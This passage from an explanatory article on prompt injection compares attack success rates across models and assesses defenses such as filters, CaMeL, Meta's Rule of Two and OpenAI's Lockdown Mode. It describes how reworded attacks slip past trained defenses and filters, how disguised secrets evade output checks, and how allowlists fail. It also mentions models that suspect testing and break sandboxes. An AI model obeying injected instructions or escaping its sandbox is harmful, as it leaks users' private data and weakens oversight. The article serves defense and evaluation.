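The same model without SecAlign let through 21.2%. Identical runs in the study could differ by about 13 percentage points, so the difference doesn't show that the training did harm. The model was also small (eight billion parameters), and SecAlign's developers had trained it to answer questions, not to call tools. Still, the result is a reason to test defenses against attacks they weren't designed for. GPT-4o, an older model, resisted all ten kinds of openly worded attack in the study but leaked in 40% of trials after rewording.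 An attacker who tried three wordings of one effective method would succeed about 96% of the time.

### Success rates in system cards and outside tests

In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) quotes results from the system card for Claude Opus 5, the document in which Anthropic describes its tests of the new model. The results include Gray Swan's test of indirect injection on several companies' models.

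| Model | Attack succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Meta's Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

With a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8.

Google's newest models did about as well in late 2026, when Gray Swan began publishing its own results. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives attack success rates within 15 attempts of 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, the two best scores. The worst was 94.3%, for an open model from Nvidia. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* says Claude models were close behind Google's. These results aren't directly comparable with Opus 5's earlier 2.0%, which would have beaten both Gemini models,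 because Gray Swan had either changed the test or left Opus 5 out.

An attack's success rate also depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an attack that failed in all 200 attempts when the model was writing code in a restricted environment. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt. Within 200 attempts, it succeeded in 78.6% of cases without extra safeguards and in 57.1% with them.

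A later model, Opus 4.8, was vulnerable in coding too. In one test, 7.03% of single injection attempts succeeded, VentureBeat reports from the model's system card. Safeguards reduced this to 2.09%. The attempts came from an adaptive attack tool made by Gray Swan. Such tools improve from one card to the next, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean a weaker model.

The best result so far is for browsing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. The tests used Anthropic's own software, so a developer who connects the same model to different tools may not get the same protection.

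Anthropic has since released newer models. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the September 2026 card, notes a further improvement against indirect injection. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that, compared with other recent Claude models, the two released in November more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict.

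### How a 1% success rate accumulates

In an earlier Anthropic test, an attacker who adapted and combined several known techniques succeeded 1% of the time. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes this as a meaningful risk and the problem as unsolved.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

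1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.01 this gives:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 15 | 14.0% |
| 69 | 50.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 200 | 86.6% |

If an assistant obeys 1% of the malicious emails it reads, a persistent attacker can still succeed against a single mailbox, because sending a hundred emails takes only a few seconds. The attacker can also send one email to each of many people. If 1,000 assistants read the same email and each has a 1% chance of obeying it, ten will obey on average.

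Real attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates for that model of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. Starting from 4.7%, the formula for independent attempts predicts 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred.

The likely explanation is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack has a 2% chance in half of all situations and no chance in the rest. The average is still 1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in only

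0.5 × (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) ≈ 43%

of situations, and can never pass 50%. An attacker who learns from each failure could do better than this. Attempts at random against a fixed set of situations will do no better than the simple formula, and usually worse.

### Filters and the case for layers

A filter is separate software, often a smaller model, that examines text before the assistant reads it or checks what the assistant is about to do. Its job is easier than the assistant's because it only has to judge. In *The Framing Gap*, a small model that looked only for instructions to reveal a secret flagged all 80 reworded attacks and no harmless pages, even though the agent often obeyed those attacks. The researchers treat this as the best case because they had told the filter what kinds of behavior to look for.

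Checking the output was less reliable. A filter that searched outgoing messages for the secret caught it in plain text but missed it when it was disguised. The researchers then updated the filter to undo several disguises, but it failed every time on one they hadn't included.

Willison has a stricter standard. Companies sell filters that they say catch 95% of attacks, but he considers 95% a failing grade in security. An attacker can try many attacks and keep using the 5% that work. Even if the attacker picks them at random, 14 attempts are more likely than not to include one that works. Separating commands from data largely ended SQL injection, but nobody has found an equivalent for language models.

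Developers say they don't rely on any one filter. Microsoft layers several defenses, according to PYMNTS, including hardened operator instructions, a technique called spotlighting that sets untrusted text apart, and a detector called Prompt Shields. If the model resists 95% of attacks and a filter catches 95% of the rest, 0.25% succeed.

That multiplication assumes that the layers fail on different attacks. An injection that reads like an ordinary request from the user may get past both the model and the filter for the same reason, so the second layer adds little. For Opus 4.8, the benefit was modest. Its safeguards stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, but if attempts were independent, an attacker would need only about four attempts against the safeguards to have the same chance of success as one attempt without them.

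Defenses like these are worth having because most attackers are not persistent, and each blocked attack spares a victim. But they are a poor basis for deciding whether an assistant can safely combine private mail, strangers' messages and web access. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. When making that decision, it is safer to assume that some injections will succeed and consider what they could do.

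### CaMeL: making the plan before reading

CaMeL, a design that Edoardo Debenedetti, Florian Tramèr and others proposed in 2025, starts from this assumption. It divides the assistant's work between two models and uses ordinary software to control the tools.

Suppose a user writes, "Summarize today's emails from my landlord and send the summary to Alice." CaMeL handles the request as follows.

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the list of tools, but no emails. It writes a short program that searches the mail, has the messages summarized, looks up Alice in the user's contacts and sends her the result.
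2. Software runs the program one step at a time. The search returns the landlord's emails, which the planning model never sees.
3. A second model reads the emails and writes the summary. It has no tools, so if an email tells it to forward the whole mailbox, it has no means of doing so. It also can't add a step to the program.
4. The software keeps a record of where each piece of data came from and who may see it. The summary carries the restrictions of the emails behind it.
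5. Before the software sends anything, it checks the data against a set of rules. Alice's address came from the user's contacts and the user named her as the recipient, so the message can go out.

The fixed program prevents an injection from introducing a new action, such as a payment. The record of sources guards against attacks that misuse an action the user did request. If the user had asked to send the summary to whatever address the landlord gave, the address would come from untrusted content, and the software could block the message or ask the user. Neither defense depends on recognizing an injection, so the wording of the attack makes no difference.

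*The Framing Gap* tested a simplified version of CaMeL that kept the two separate models but not the full system for tracking data. One model chose the tool call without seeing the web page, and the other read the page without having the secret. None of the 80 reworded attacks succeeded, compared with 32.5% under SecAlign. The paper also reports no leaks in another 130 trials, although it elsewhere mentions one slip by the planning model in 100.

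The assistant still produced a useful summary in nine of ten trials with harmless pages. The sample is small and the task is easy, since the assistant can plan a summary without knowing what the page says. The researchers point out that in CaMeL's own tests, usefulness fell substantially more on tasks where the next step depends on what the assistant reads. For example, a user may want the assistant to read an error message and then decide how to fix the program. A plan written in advance can't cover every possible error, and letting the message determine the next step would make the assistant vulnerable to injected instructions again.

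Someone also has to write the rules about where data may go, and overly strict ones would lead to constant requests for permission. Microsoft's FIDES system also controls the flow of information, according to PYMNTS.

A simpler limit is an allowlist of destinations, which also stopped every attack in *The Framing Gap*, but the test had only one trusted address. Anthropic's and Microsoft's allowlists failed because an attacker could use a service on the list.

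### Meta's Rule of Two

Few developers will rebuild an assistant around two models. Meta's Rule of Two, which the company published in October 2025, is a quicker check. It asks whether an agent can

- read untrusted content,
- reach private data or sensitive systems,
- change something or communicate outward.

Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these abilities unless a person supervises it. A mail assistant that reads both strangers' messages and private ones would need approval before sending anything. A research agent with no access to private data could browse without supervision. So could an agent that makes payroll changes, if it read only the company's own records.

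Unlike Willison's lethal trifecta, the rule also covers changes that don't leak data. To follow it strictly, Anthropic would have to keep the summary of the user out of Claude's context while Claude browsed, or have the user approve each page. Anthropic instead limited the links Claude could follow. This leaves Claude with all three abilities but restricts the third.

An agent with only two of the abilities can still be unsafe. Cline's issue-sorting agent read text from strangers and could run commands but had no access to the publishing keys. A developer could have counted two abilities and approved it, but the shared cache still exposed the keys. Anyone applying the rule has to consider what the agent's changes can affect later, as well as what it can reach now.

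### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI offers a limit of this kind in ChatGPT as an optional setting called Lockdown Mode, which it intends for people who handle sensitive data. It introduced the setting for organizations in February 2026 and began extending it to all plans in June, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*.

In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads saved copies of web pages instead of contacting the live site. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting also turns off Deep Research and agent mode, stops ChatGPT from retrieving web images or downloading files for analysis, and prevents users from giving generated code network access. ShadowLeak needed Deep Research, and ZombieAgent needed a live request for each letter, so neither attack would work in Lockdown Mode as Radware built it. OpenAI ordinarily checks addresses to decide which requests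 are safe to send, whereas Lockdown Mode avoids most requests.

OpenAI acknowledges that Lockdown Mode has limits. Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that an injection could still reach the model through a saved page. An uploaded file could also contain one. OpenAI says such text can still affect ChatGPT's behavior and make an answer wrong.

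Connected services are another gap. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access and changes that conflict with its protections. In company-managed workspaces, it doesn't switch off every connected app, and administrators have to choose which ones to allow. OpenAI advises them not to enable an app's write actions unless they are sure an attacker can't see the result, which is the right test for a leak like the one Miggo found in Google Calendar.

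Lockdown Mode doesn't affect Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, or ChatGPT's memory, and users can switch the mode off for a single chat. An instruction that entered memory from an uploaded file during a locked chat could therefore still be there in a later, unlocked chat, when ChatGPT can send requests again. People who use Lockdown Mode for confidential work would do well to turn memory off separately.

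### What works against promoted sources

Most of these defenses do little about a page written to get a model to cite or recommend it. Training and filters can help when the page contains a command, but they mostly miss fake reviews, which don't contain commands.

CaMeL would protect the user's money and mail from a promotional page, but the page could still mislead the user. If someone asks for the best camera, the plan is to search, read the results and write a recommendation. The model that reads the results can't call a tool, but it can still pass on a false claim as true. The Rule of Two also permits this, since a search assistant with no private data and no power to change anything has only one of the three abilities. It is still possible in Lockdown Mode, according to OpenAI, and a saved copy of a page could even contain a planted comment that moderators have since deleted.

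Ye and colleagues suggest that an enthusiastic product page could also influence a model that confuses the sources of text, by making the model itself more enthusiastic and leading it to recommend a purchase. They did not test this and leave it as a question for future research.

The useful defenses control what evidence the model relies on. An operator can restrict a search to chosen sites or require independent support for a claim, though both can exclude legitimate sources. Asking the user before saving a preference would block many memories planted by injected instructions.

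CaMeL's record of where data came from could also help here, although CaMeL uses it for a different purpose. A shopping assistant that kept such a record could show that its praise for a camera came only from the manufacturer's website, or that three favorable reviews all appeared on sites registered in the same week. The software would have to collect those details itself. The assistant still couldn't determine whether the camera was good, but the user would know whose opinion they were getting.
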